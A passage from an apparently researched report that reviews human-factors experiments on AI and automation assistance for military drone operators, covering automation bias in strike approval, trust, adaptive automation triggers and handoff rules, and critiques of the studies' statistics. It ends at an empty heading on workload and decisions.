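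The cueing system was right 60% of the time for all the students, but the type of error differed. For half of them, it signalled all ten enemies in each 15-minute run but gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it gave no false alarms but signalled only two of the ten enemies. Each student did one run watching video from a robot that drove itself, one that added examining still images from the robot, and one driving the robot by joystick. The gunner also had to report civilians, whom the system never signalled.

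| Share found from the vehicle | Watching the robot's video | Examining its images | Driving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies, with many false alarms | 78% | 55% | 64% |
| Enemies, with many misses | 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Civilians, with many false alarms | 33% | 44% | 32% |
| Civilians, with many misses | 58% | 47% | 41% |

Students whose system missed eight enemies in ten still found at least half, so they must have searched for themselves. Students whose system gave false alarms were cued to every enemy but missed 22% to 45% of them, either because they ignored some cues or were too busy to act on them. Students also found more enemies when they only had to watch the robot's video than in the other two conditions. The workload from the robot therefore limited how much the cues could help with gunnery.

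Students who rated themselves as good at controlling their attention did better with the system that missed enemies than with the one that gave false alarms. They kept looking for enemies themselves instead of relying on the system. With false alarms, they seem to have stopped responding to cues, including correct ones. Students who rated themselves as poor at controlling their attention did better with false alarms, because they followed the cues, and did badly when the system missed most enemies. These students seemed to rely on the cues more as the robot task became harder. This is the best evidence in these experiments that load makes some people follow assistance uncritically, but the comparison involved 12 students and was not statistically significant.

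A false alarm wastes the operator's time, but if the AI misses an enemy, the operator may never look for it. Which error is worse for a drone crew depends partly on how busy the operator is. During a burst of six events, eight false alarms at ten seconds each would add 80 seconds of work. During a quiet watch, the same 80 seconds would hardly matter, and a missed launcher could lead to the loss of a drone.

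### Trust, confidence and personality

Whether people use an aid depends on how they compare it with themselves. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, an Army Research Laboratory paper, Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) predict that use depends on the difference in reliability between the aid and doing the task by hand. They note that operators often rely on aids too little as well as too much. Lee and Moray (1994) found that people tended to work by hand when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and to use the automation more when trust was higher.

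An operator who makes almost no mistakes working by hand in training has good reason to keep an 80% accurate aid switched off. In a burst, her accuracy may fall below the aid's, but her confidence, built up on quieter days, may not fall with it. This helps explain why it is difficult to choose whether to use the aid in a burst. Asking operators only how much they trust the software would miss this problem. In a Navy simulation, 81 student pilots who each managed three helicopter drones reported both how much they trusted the software that helped with sensor images and how confident they were that they could do the job without it. Units could ask the same two questions after an easy run and again after a hard one.

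People's stated trust in a system may also not match how they use it. In Chen and Terrence's experiment, students with good and poor attentional control rated their trust in the cueing system similarly but used it in opposite ways.

Experience with reliable software can also make people careless. Ruff and Calhoun report that people in one of their simulations failed to notice a wrong route after highly automated software had given them a series of correct ones. They did better when they had to do more of the planning themselves. Operators should therefore see the software fail in training before they depend on it in combat.

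Personality affects how much people hand over to automation. In another of Ruff and Calhoun's experiments, participants could change the level of automation of an image task at any time. Highly extraverted people chose management by exception, and less extraverted people chose management by consent. The researchers call the correlation very strong, but their summary gives neither its size nor the number of participants. People who set the level themselves were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display, but slightly slower at the image task, than people using a version in which the software adjusted it. Choosing the level may therefore keep an operator alert but slow the task slightly.

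Gaming experience may also matter. Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, found that students with more video-game experience felt less distress and performed better in a simulation with the same two levels of automation and task load. Differences between men and women disappeared once Lin accounted for gaming experience. Gamers may be more used to screens like the simulator's, so their advantage could shrink with training.

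These findings are too uneven to justify choosing operators by a personality test, but they suggest that a crew's average use of assistance can be misleading. If one operator starts the software at every opportunity and another never does, the unit needs to know which one will be on shift.

### Approving the use of force

Uncritical approval matters most when the software recommends a strike, but it also saves a lot of time in a burst. If the operator in the six-event example stops checking the software's output and approves each recommendation in five seconds, the average wait falls from 57.5 seconds to 32.5. That is shorter than with any other way of handling a burst that begins before she has started the assistance. If one recommendation in five is wrong, however, she approves more than one wrong action per burst on average. A trial that scored only waiting time would miss these errors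 and rate her above operators who check the recommendations.

The MIT experiment provides some evidence of such mistakes, though it is weaker than its researchers suggest. Superiors sometimes cancelled a target by text message after the mission had started, and an operator who missed the message could let an aircraft attack it anyway. The 12 operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the harder sessions and one in the easier ones. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports that the superactive version scored best on several measures but had more of these errors. Cummings and Mitchell suspect automation bias as the cause.

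But operators who had only the table, and fired every weapon themselves, also destroyed more wrong targets than those with the two intermediate versions. Automation bias can't explain their mistakes, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Errors rose more clearly with the number of events. An operator too busy to read that a target is off the list may attack it with or without automation.

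Until recently there was little evidence on how soldiers respond to AI advice about targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Because the advice came whether or not they wanted it, the experiment measured how much participants depended on it, not whether they would have asked for it.

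The analysis covered automation bias, defined as switching to a wrong answer that the AI recommended, and algorithm aversion, defined as rejecting the AI's correct advice. It used only the easier trials, in which people could check the aircraft for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
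| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong advice. They switched almost twice as often when the experimenters said that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they said that testing was still under way. Members of the public in this age group did not make this distinction.

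Kahn and colleagues read the last row of the table as showing that both groups were reluctant to accept good advice. This is doubtful because the analysis seems to include almost all the easier trials with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516. The true rate of algorithm aversion could therefore be much lower than 44%.

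It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues point to military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove this. The cadets had much more AI knowledge and experience than the public, but participants' scores for AI knowledge and experience did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, although the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The surveys were also three years apart, and the public took theirs in 2022, before most people had used AI chatbots.

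The experiment probably makes people look more careful than they would be at a control station. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, so they had a position to defend, whereas in the drone simulations the software's recommendation was already on the screen when the person opened the task. Participants also judged one aircraft at a time, with no other vehicles waiting and no one shooting at them. The 8.3% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often an officer supervising drones would approve a wrong strike.

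Rejecting correct information can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. Training that only teaches operators to doubt the software would make such mistakes more likely. Kahn and colleagues also point out that operators with no personal bias may approve wrong strikes because they are following standing procedures that require more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants.

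A requirement for human approval therefore does little if the approval takes five seconds in the middle of a burst. A unit can protect the decision by having the operator record her own identification of a target before the software shows its recommendation, as the cadets did, and by letting her delay a strike without penalty. The other drones wait longer as a result, but the unit can recover some of that time by starting assistance early for routes and sensor checks, where mistakes are usually easier to correct. Cummings and Mitchell similarly accept higher automation for reconnaissance, but doubt that software should release weapons by default with the operator able only to veto the release.

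## Letting the system decide when assistance starts

An operator who has to start AI assistance herself may start it too late or not at all. With adaptive automation, the control station starts it according to a rule. Designers then have to decide what triggers the help, where to set the threshold, which task the software takes over, whether the operator must approve first, and when she gets the task back.

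### What triggers the help

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list four basic triggers, which designers can also combine. For a drone crew they might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Four drones need new routes at the same moment | Designers have to foresee the event, and the rule ignores how well the operator is coping |
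| Falling performance | Two requests go unanswered for 30 seconds | Help comes after the operator has fallen behind |
| Body signals | Heart rate rises above the operator's usual range | Signals lag, and heat or fear can change them too |
| Workload model | The software adds up the demands of current and planned tasks | The forecast is the same for a novice and a veteran |

A delay in starting assistance matters when tasks arrive in a burst. In the earlier example of six simultaneous 30-second tasks, suppose that assistance cuts each task to 15 seconds and that the system starts it without any work by the operator. If the trigger fires as the burst begins, the average wait falls from 75 seconds to 37.5. If it fires 30 seconds late, the average wait is 50 seconds, and if it fires 90 seconds late, the average is 67.5 seconds. Body signals can take minutes to respond, so by themselves they would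 miss much of the burst. The number of waiting vehicles, which the control station already has, rises as soon as the burst begins.

If a unit uses body signals to trigger assistance, it should set the threshold for each person. *Simulation-based Cognitive Workload Modeling And Evaluation Of Adaptive Automation Invoking And Revoking Strategies* (Rusnock, 2013) cites a 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell in which these signals triggered assistance on a drone task. Performance improved by 50% with individual thresholds and by 35% with thresholds based on the group average.

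The trigger may not have to follow the operator's state. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) changed the level of automation according to performance in one group and elapsed time in another, in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*. The two groups performed about equally well, although the performance rule changed the level significantly more often. Some of the benefit of adaptive automation may therefore come from the change itself, which could make an operator more attentive.

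### A trigger based on performance

The two experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues are among the few that tested adaptive automation with both an air and a ground vehicle. In each, 16 young adults supervised one simulated aircraft and one ground robot in five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that the aircraft found, told the robot what to do when it stopped, acknowledged their own call sign on the radio, and answered questions about the situation. An icon on the map also moved eight times per mission, and they pressed the space bar whenever they noticed that it had.

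The first experiment had no automation and served to set the difficulty. People noticed 13% of the icons that moved while the robot's status bar was flashing and 35% of those that moved while they were working on the aircraft's targets. While they were working on the targets, they noticed 42% when the aircraft found 10 targets and 28% when it found 20.

In the second experiment, the aircraft always found 20 targets, and software could take over identifying them. Each person flew 12 missions across three conditions, some with a lower radio load and some with a higher one. In one condition, the software was never used. In another, it started halfway through the mission for everyone. In the adaptive condition, it started halfway through only if the person had scored below 50% on the first four icon changes. A message announced when the software started, and it stayed on until the end of the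 mission.

| | No software | Started for everyone | Started if score was below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The software clearly helped. Parasuraman and colleagues also conclude that starting it based on performance is better than starting it for everyone, since the differences in icon changes and workload were significant, though the difference in answers was not. That conclusion is hard to accept because the two conditions were identical in 60 of 64 missions. At the higher radio load, every participant in the adaptive condition scored below the threshold, so they all got the same software at the same moment as participants in the other condition. At the lower load, the software did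 not start in only four of 32 missions. The advantage remained when the researchers left out the people who had not received help, so something other than the trigger must have produced it, perhaps chance.

So few people passed because the threshold was 50%, while average scores in the first experiment had ranged from 9% to 44% depending on the condition. Since the rule triggered assistance for nearly every operator, it worked much like starting assistance at a fixed time. The score was also based on just four icons, so noticing one more could decide whether a person got help.

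### Choosing the threshold and the task

The system gives unneeded help if its workload threshold is too low and late help if it is too high. Rusnock studied the choice of threshold with a computer simulation of an operator who received information from several unmanned systems, watched a map for changes and searched for threats such as enemy soldiers. The simulation scored the operator's workload from moment to moment, and software took over the map task whenever the score exceeded the threshold. Rusnock built the simulation with data from human participants, but no people took part in the tests of adaptive automation.

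Raising the threshold from 10 to 24 made little difference, and neither did raising it from 25 to 40, but the benefit of assistance dropped sharply between 24 and 25. In the busiest scenario, average workload was 20.6 without assistance, 16.6 with a threshold of 24 and 18.8 with a threshold of 25. This is probably because the workload score jumps when tasks start and end instead of rising smoothly. Where a control station calculates workload from a task model, designers should find those jumps before tuning the threshold, because small changes between them make little difference.

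The software should also take over a task that is causing the overload. In Rusnock's simulation, it always took the map task. Some settings brought workload down to the target range of 1.5 to 7.5 when the map was the busy task, but none did when the overload came from a heavy search for threats. Similarly, taking over the routes of two quiet drones will do little for an operator who is occupied with a camera image, unless those routes also need her attention.

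Researchers disagree about which tasks the system should take over. According to Rusnock's review, one group recommends the tasks most at risk of failure, so that the software acts as a safety net. Another recommends repetitive, less critical tasks, so that people keep the important decisions. The two rules can conflict during a burst of activity, because the task most at risk may be a strike decision, which the second rule would leave to people.

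Linked tasks are probably best handed over together. Ruff and Calhoun describe a simulation in which people first assigned new imaging tasks to drones and then rerouted the drones to match. People finished each step faster when both had a similar level of automation than when only one was highly automated. A follow-up with a higher task load again found better performance with similar levels. People with mixed levels seemed to make mode errors, acting on a wrong belief about what the software was doing. Adaptive automation makes such errors more likely because the division of work keeps changing.

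### Asking first or taking over

In a voluntary handoff, the system suggests that the software take a task and the operator agrees, while in a forced handoff the software takes the task without the operator's agreement. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a study of 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours.

The aviators in the experiment worked on a desktop cockpit task battery, with no unmanned systems. They kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, managed fuel tanks, responded to warning lights and retuned radios when they heard their call sign. The trigger for assistance was also simulated. The researchers had scored all 192 combinations of tasks in the workload model IMPRINT, and the software looked up the scores for the current combination and for the next five seconds of the script. Software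 in a combat control station could not look ahead this way, because combat is not scripted.

When workload crossed the upper threshold, the software picked the task whose removal would reduce workload most. In voluntary sessions, a switch turned red to suggest handing over the task, and the aviator decided whether to do so. In forced sessions, the software took the task, and the aviator could neither refuse nor take it back. In half the sessions of each kind, a panel explained the automation by showing the estimated workload and the thresholds. Every aviator worked through all four combinations for ten minutes each.

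| | Voluntary, no panel | Voluntary, panel | Forced, no panel | Forced, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Noticing the current state (0 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Radio task score (0 to 100) | 62 | 77 | 48 | 41 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 12% | 14% | 18% | 33% |
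| NASA-TLX workload | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 62.2 |

Voluntary handoffs preserved the aviators' understanding. To measure this, aviators were asked, among other things, which tasks the software had handled in the previous round, which is easier to answer for someone who made the handoff herself. The advantage is still real, because a drone operator also needs to know which drones the software is steering. Radio work was also much better with voluntary handoffs, but aviators noticed the current state of the display significantly better when the handoff was forced.

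Vogl and colleagues measured trust through questionnaires, use of the automation and eye tracking, and also found more trust when handoffs were voluntary. The questionnaire answers barely differed. The clearest difference was that aviators spent less time watching the fuel task after agreeing to hand it over, which the researchers interpret as trust. But the software was designed to score only about 80% on that task, so it is unclear whether watching it less was wise.

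The evidence for the third finding, that explanations raised workload, is weaker than it looks. The finding comes from a score combining ten measures, while NASA-TLX ratings stayed between about 60 and 62 in all four conditions. Only two of the ten measures differed significantly on their own, how efficiently aviators combined their tasks and how well they responded to the lights. The published averages for both were better with the panel. Efficiency, for example, was 0.76 and 0.83 with it and 0.62 and 0.64 without. The researchers reversed the signs of these scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and they may have misread the result. They also write that aviators foresaw events better without the panel, but their averages show the opposite. An extra panel may still distract a busy operator, but this experiment does not show that it does.

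### The case for taking over without asking

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs as the default and forced ones for emergencies, such as avoiding a collision. They also note two drawbacks of voluntary handoffs. The operator must read, judge and answer each suggestion, which takes attention, and an overloaded, distracted or incapacitated operator may not answer at all.

In the burst of six, suppose that answering a suggestion takes five seconds:

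| What happens when the burst begins | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| The software starts without asking | 37.5 s | 75 s |
| The operator agrees immediately | 42.5 s | 80 s |
| She finishes her first task by hand, then agrees | 54 s | 95 s |
| She never sees the suggestion | 75 s | 150 s |

Asking has little downside if the operator answers promptly. She may not if she is concentrating on a camera image, which is when she most needs the help. The aviators didn't face this problem to the same degree. Their average workload ratings during the task were between 5.0 and 5.5 on a ten-point scale, and software did their tasks for only 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the condition. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about operators who are too busy to respond.

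One compromise is to ask the operator before the mission. Rusnock describes a proposal by Arciszewski and colleagues for "working agreements", in which the operator sets how far the software may go with each kind of task. A drone operator could agree that the software may reroute any drone with no target in view whenever four or more are waiting, but may never take over identifying a target. The software could then act without interrupting her, and she would still have chosen what it does. She would need a clear signal that the handoff had happened and a quick way to reverse it.

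Another compromise is to increase the help in steps. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, built such an assistant for German military helicopter crews. The commander guides several reconnaissance drones from the cockpit while the other pilot flies the helicopter. The assistant compares the mission plan with what the crew is doing, which it infers from their button presses, gaze and speech. It reacts to a neglected task, a predicted workload peak or a critical event such as a threat to a drone, and then chooses the mildest step that should work:

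1. If the crew is already dealing with the problem, it does nothing.
2. If the crew has overlooked the problem but has capacity to handle it, it displays a message and highlights the relevant objects.
3. If the extra task would overload the crew, it makes the job easier, for example by offering a button that carries out a proposed solution or by raising the level of automation.
4. If the crew can't handle the problem and the risk is high, it takes over the task, announces this in a synthetic voice and adds the task to a list on the display.

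Brand and Schulte tested the assistant with trained military pilots in a helicopter simulator. The assistant's logic suits drone crews because it forces a handoff only when doing nothing would be worse. But it depends heavily on the plan. If a crew abandons its route under fire for good reasons, the software may classify this as neglecting tasks and add messages to an already busy cockpit.

### Giving the task back

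If the system returns a task too early, the operator is overloaded again, and if it returns the task too late, she may have lost track of it. The simplest rule stops the help when workload falls below the level that started it. But because the help itself lowers workload, this rule can make the help switch rapidly on and off. Rusnock warns that such rapid handoffs could confuse and stress operators and make them distrust the system.

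Suppose a control station estimates workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, and assistance lowers it by 15 points. Without assistance, the operator's workload is 68 for half a minute and then drops to 50. The table shows each estimate and whether assistance is on after it, under three rules. The first rule starts assistance at 60 and stops it below 60. The second starts it at 60 and stops it below 45. The third has the same thresholds as the first but keeps assistance on for at least 20 seconds.

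| Time | Workload without help | One threshold | Two thresholds | Minimum of 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 68 | 68, on | 68, on | 68, on |
| 10 s | 68 | 53, off | 53, on | 53, on |
| 15 s | 68 | 68, on | 53, on | 53, on |
| 20 s | 68 | 53, off | 53, on | 53, on |
| 25 s | 68 | 68, on | 53, on | 53, off |
| 30 s | 68 | 53, off | 53, on | 68, on |
| 35 s | 50 | 50, off | 35, off | 35, on |
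| 40 s | 50 | 50, off | 50, off | 35, on |
| 45 s | 50 | 50, off | 50, off | 35, on |
| 50 s | 50 | 50, off | 50, off | 35, off |

With one threshold, the task passes between the operator and the system six times. If the operator needs ten seconds to resume it, the three returns take up all 30 seconds of the busy period. With two thresholds, the task passes between them only twice. The gap between the thresholds has to be at least as large as the relief the help gives, which is 15 points here. If the lower threshold were 55, the help would stop at the estimate of 53 and the repeated switching would return.

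The minimum duration reduces the handoffs to four, but the system returns the task to the operator once in the middle of the busy period and keeps it for 15 seconds after the workload has dropped. Designers can combine a minimum duration with two thresholds, which also protects against a single odd sensor reading. They could also delay the return until no vehicle is waiting.

Rusnock's simulation compared both remedies. In every case help started when the workload score exceeded 24, and the table gives the average score in the two scenarios with the highest task load:

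| Rule for stopping the help | Busy map | Busy search for threats |
|---|---|---|
| No help at all | 13.9 | 20.6 |
| Stops below 24 | 12.2 | 16.5 |
| Stops below 10 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Stops below 5 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| Stays on for at least 1 second | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Stays on for at least 10 seconds | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| Stays on for at least 30 seconds | 5.9 | 10.5 |

A minimum duration lowered workload more than any separate stopping threshold, and most of the gain came within the first ten seconds. Lowering the stopping threshold from 24 to 10 did almost nothing, probably because the score skipped over the values in between. Rusnock prefers thresholds when situation awareness matters most, because situation awareness fell further with long durations. But the simulation measured it by how much the operator watched the map and how many changes she identified, which was the work the software had taken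 over, so some of that loss was built into the measure. The results also don't include how often the task switched between the operator and the software, so they can't show which rule would annoy an operator less.

### Adaptive or adaptable

Studies that directly compare systems that start assistance automatically with systems that let the operator start it have mixed results. In an experiment by Bailey and colleagues, students who could automate their task by pressing a button did so only 7% of the time on average, according to Rusnock's review. The group whose automation followed their brain signals performed better and reported lower workload. In the Air Force comparison that Ruff and Calhoun describe, neither approach was better on every task.

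Reminders may offer some of the benefits of both approaches. In a 2011 experiment by Sauer and colleagues, which Rusnock also reviews, some people could change the level of automation whenever they liked, some also got a prompt every five minutes, and some had to change the level at each prompt. Those who had to change it used more automation than those who only got prompts, and performed slightly better than either of the other groups. All three groups chose more automation under stress but kept it after the stress had passed, which is a reason for the system to suggest when operators should take a task back as well as when to hand one over. Prompts every five minutes would be too infrequent for a three-minute burst of work, so a drone crew would need prompts based on the number of waiting vehicles.

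## Choosing what the assistance does and shows

Assistance can shorten an operator's queue by removing tasks, making them quicker, or getting the operator to them sooner. Each form of help also brings work of its own:

| Form of help | Work it removes | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a preset team task | Giving each vehicle a separate order | Checking that the task suits every vehicle |
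| Assigning vehicles to areas or targets | Working out which vehicle goes where | Checking the plan, and again when a vehicle drops out |
| Recommending the next action | Comparing the options | Reading and judging the advice |
| Directing attention | Searching the displays for trouble | Interruptions and false alarms |
| Summarising | Reading separate feeds and messages | Finding out what the summary left out |
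| Taking commands in ordinary language | Menus and map clicks | Confirming that the software understood |

The best choice of assistance depends on where the operator's time goes. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, vehicles waited more than four minutes when the operator had not noticed they were in trouble, and a faster route planner would have done little to shorten those waits.

### Preset tasks and reassigning vehicles

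Engineers call a preset team task a "play". The operator starts its stored steps with one order, which can direct several drones at once. This saves the operator work, but not when each drone needs something different.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues) describes a NASA trial of an assistant that recommends plays. Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. With these plays, they could order drones home, land them immediately, or give one drone the rest of another's route. Pilots had the plays in every session, so the trial measured what the assistant added. The assistant displayed a mission risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a chat message when the score changed. Once the score reached 50, it recommended a play and preselected the affected drones.

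Each pilot flew two 15-minute sessions with the assistant and two without. In one session of each pair, a drone's battery drained abnormally fast, and in the other, bad weather closed in on all four drones.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Also gave that drone's route to another | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
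| Average time to the first order, battery fault | 77.5 s | 43.0 s |
| Average time to the first order, weather | 66.8 s | 33.5 s |

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant differences in objective performance, which understates their result. Eight pilots acted on the battery fault only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. If the assistant had no effect, the chance of all eight differences going the same way would be below 1%. The average times also make the unassisted sessions look better than they were, because they leave out pilots who never acted.

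The researchers scripted the warnings to match the events, so the pilots never received a false alarm or bad advice. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommended play both times, and the tenth acted before the recommendation appeared. The trial therefore can't show whether pilots would have caught a wrong recommendation, which matters more in combat than when flying over a wildfire.

### Advice on the next action

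An advising agent recommends what to do next and leaves the decision to the operator. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built one for a search-and-rescue task in which one operator supervised six simulated drones over a town. Software divided the area among the drones whether or not the agent was on. The operator confirmed or rejected possible victims, dealt with stuck drones, and set the drones' altitude and speed and the confidence threshold for the image software's alerts.

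The agent's advice comes from a model of how such missions usually unfold:

1. The researchers recorded people doing the task without help.
2. Software made variations of each recording by changing some of the decisions, while keeping that person's speed and error rates. This produced about 1,000 artificial missions.
3. A machine-learning model used these missions to learn how well a mission is likely to go from any given point.
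4. During a real session, the agent regularly listed the possible actions, predicted the result of each and displayed the best three.

Forty people took part. One group supplied the recordings, and the other searched for 20 minutes at a time, with and without the agent. With the agent, operators found 20% more targets and scanned 26.2% more of the area. The gain in area is the firmer result. The gain in targets was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), but a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.08.

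Much of the benefit probably came from actions that people neglect. Operators changed the search settings an average of 6.75 times with the agent, including 4.25 times on its advice, and 2.25 times without it. An agent that only recommended answering the next alert would have told them little.

The position of the advice on the screen mattered too. In a preliminary trial, the agent's messages had their own tab, and operators who felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts often missed them. Barr and colleagues then put the messages and alerts in one list, in different colours. The advice also took a few seconds to update, so operators handled many alerts before the agent had ranked them. That delay would do more harm in an attack. A model trained on past missions may also give poor advice when an enemy does something new.

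### Guiding attention without dictating it

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested how far software should control which vehicle the operator helps next. They used the maze simulation from Crandall and Cummings's 2007 experiment, in which operators score points for objects and lose points for robots left inside. From the records of 16 earlier participants, they calculated the best order of attention for each minute of the mission. In the last three minutes, for instance, sending robots into the maze had low priority. The model predicted that operators with eight robots would score nearly three points more if they followed this order.

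Twelve new participants then supervised eight robots with three versions of the controls. In the manual version they chose the robot themselves. The guided version highlighted the recommended robots but let participants choose. In the automatic version they pressed "Next" and the computer chose the robot, although they could switch off its choice of a particular robot.

Scores were slightly lower in the automatic version than in the manual and guided versions, but the differences were not significant. Operators took about 1.6 seconds longer with each robot in the automatic version than in the manual one, apparently because they had to work out the situation of a robot they had not chosen. They rated their workload lower in the automatic version, but eight of the 12 liked it least, and eight liked the guided version most.

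A small change in the equipment was also enough to spoil the model's predictions. A computer upgrade had made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15. Even after the researchers entered the new search time, the model predicted that operators would collect more objects than they did. It matched the results only when the researchers also entered the longer time that operators spent with each robot in the automatic version. Crandall and colleagues concluded that computed advice on attention should guide operators and not dictate to them, because conditions will eventually arise that a model's designers did not foresee.

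Their evidence against dictating is stronger than their evidence for guiding. People's choices matched the model's advice about 60% of the time in the guided version and 50% in the manual one, and nine of the 12 participants did not think the recommendations were ideal or important. Some said the highlighting drew their attention to robots they would not otherwise have noticed. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference in scores. The main argument for guidance is that an operator can ignore bad advice with little harm.

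### Cues from eye tracking

Software can also hold back its cues until the operator seems to have missed something. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tried this in *Eyes on the Mission* with 25 students, most of them in military training, who protected a simulated convoy from missile attack. Each student commanded three simulated drone operators, moved drones between areas, and held or rerouted the convoy. An eye tracker followed each student's gaze on the main map. If the student did not look at the right place within three seconds of an important change, such as the loss of a drone, the display showed a message, a colour change or a blinking box.

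Each student did one session with the aid and one without, and half had the aid first. The score combined the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and the reporting of late air strikes (15%). Overall, scores were significantly higher with the aid, but the gain appeared only among students who had it in their second session.

Practice could explain this pattern. If the aid and an earlier session each raised scores by about the same amount, the two gains would add up for students who had the aid second and cancel out for those who had it first. The aid would then have helped both groups. It is also possible that the aid helps only people who already know the task, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

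The aid did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption. Jei and colleagues report that 88% of students did not notice the cues, and suggest that unnoticed information may have influenced decisions. A simpler possibility is that students took the cues for an ordinary part of the display, since some said in interviews that they had reacted to messages about destroyed drones.

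### Cues through touch

Touch cues can reach an operator whose eyes are busy. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* tested a vest with 40 vibrating points on 18 people, who monitored either one self-driving car or one drone. Up to three other vehicles approached it, and the location of each vibration showed the direction of the threat. The designers used single-point vibrations because sweeping ones had confused people in pilot tests when several hazards occurred at once.

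| Average ratings when monitoring the drone | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Participants felt more aware with the vest, and their workload did not change significantly. Oddly, people with their screens switched off rated their awareness higher than people whose screens were on. The questionnaire adds ratings of understanding and available attention and subtracts the demands of the situation, so a simpler display can raise the score without giving anyone more information. The vest alone did not significantly improve the understanding ratings. Participants also reported how many vehicles were approaching and from where, but the published results include only their ratings, not how accurate those reports were.

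An operator with four drones would also need to know which drone a vibration refers to. One point on the vest for each drone might work, but the experiment involved only one vehicle at a time. Its participants had no other tasks, and a soldier in a moving vehicle might not feel the vibrations as clearly.

### Summaries and orders in ordinary language

Language models can condense reports and images into a short account and turn a sentence into orders for several drones. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for triage, the sorting of casualties by urgency. The assistant used a model that handles text and images to interpret the state of the mission and prompt the operator, while separate software flew the drone.

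Saha and colleagues had seven people monitor one simulated drone with and without the assistant, in a task that lasted about five minutes. With the assistant, participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration each about one point lower on a five-point scale, and they rated their trust in it at 4.64 out of 5. The researchers collected only ratings, so they did not measure whether participants made the right decisions or whether the assistant's guidance was correct. They urge caution about the results and have yet to test the assistant with several drones.

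A summary can mislead an operator by leaving something out. If it covers 19 trucks but not a launcher, the operator can't tell from the text that anything is missing. Supporting pictures help operators catch a different error, the report of something that isn't there. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that returns the location of each detected incident with the camera frames used to detect it. The operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire. One AI agent plans the mission for up to five drones by writing code, and a separate agent for each drone verifies what that drone finds. No operators took part in the tests, so the effect on their workload is unknown.

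Speaking an order lets operators keep their eyes on the map, which is especially useful to a pilot who is also flying. But *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the value of spoken feedback depended on how busy the operator was. It recommends adjusting the amount of speech to the operator's workload and checking the meaning of each command before the drones carry it out.

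Language models may also respond too slowly. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with drone or robotics experience watched clips of drones doing various tasks. They generally preferred the language-model system, but less so for long sequences of actions, where it was noticeably slow. Because they did not supervise the drones, their preferences are weak evidence about workload or mistakes in combat.

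### Why lower workload may not mean better decisions

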